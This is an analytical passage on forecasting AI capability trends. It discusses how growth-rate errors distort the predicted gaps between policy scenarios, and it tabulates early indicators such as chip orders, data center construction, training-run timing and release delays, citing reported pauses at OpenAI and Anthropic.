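The error here was in the growth rate, which many policies affect, so it also made the predicted gap between scenarios too small. An error that multiplied every time horizon by the same amount would have cancelled out of that gap. A forecaster in April 2025 who thought a policy would halve growth would have predicted a gap of 1.3 doublings after 18 months. Time horizons actually doubled about 4.4 times, so halving that growth would have produced a gap of 2.2 doublings. The forecaster would therefore have expected the scenarios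 to separate later than they would have at the actual growth rate.

Errors of this size also make it easy to see policy effects that don't exist. If a government had relaxed its AI rules in January 2026, people could have credited that change for OpenAI's loss falling seven times faster from the following month. Comparing companies only partly solves this problem. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's index scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, about a year apart. Someone who compared the two in 2025, treating Anthropic as the cautious company and OpenAI as the fast one, could have mistaken that difference in timing for an effect of caution.

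### Indicators that would show a split early

Since capability measurements come late and are imprecise, anyone watching for a split between scenarios should also watch the steps that lead to it.

| Indicator | When it would change | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip orders | Half a year or more before the chips arrive | Investors, from company accounts and guidance |
| Data center construction | One to three and a half years before a large site is ready | Anyone with satellite images and permits |
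| Compute for experiments and training | Weeks to months before capabilities respond | The company |
| Start dates of large training runs | Several months before a new model is finished | The company |
| Pretraining loss | Before the model's release | The company, unless it publishes the figures |
| Time between finishing and releasing a model | As soon as a release rule takes effect | Evaluators with access to internal models |

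Orders would give the longest warning of an investment scenario. In the earlier example of flat spending, new orders are about 40% below the baseline in the first year, but the stock of compute does not change until the third. Construction follows the orders and is easier for outsiders to verify. Neither would reveal a training cap, which could take effect without changing how data centers look from above.

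Outsiders can't see the most useful indicators for caps and voluntary slowdowns. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports, based on OpenAI's own statements, that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, but nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the run begin. Tech Trenches still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had reported one in the prospectus for its share offering, where a false statement carries legal risk.

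Even a real six-week delay would be too short to detect in a single measurement of time horizons. The hold on OpenAI's largest training run could matter much more if it lasts, because it would then limit every later model built on that run.

Delays in releasing models need the most care when interpreting results, because the best public model may lag behind the best existing one. This happened for four months when Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. According to thezvi, Anthropic estimated the company's speed-up at about 1.7 in the report it published with one of its Haiku models, and including more recent internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9. If a government introduced longer safety testing, public models would fall behind the trend within months, and capabilities would appear to have slowed. Regular measurements of unreleased models would show whether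 they had.
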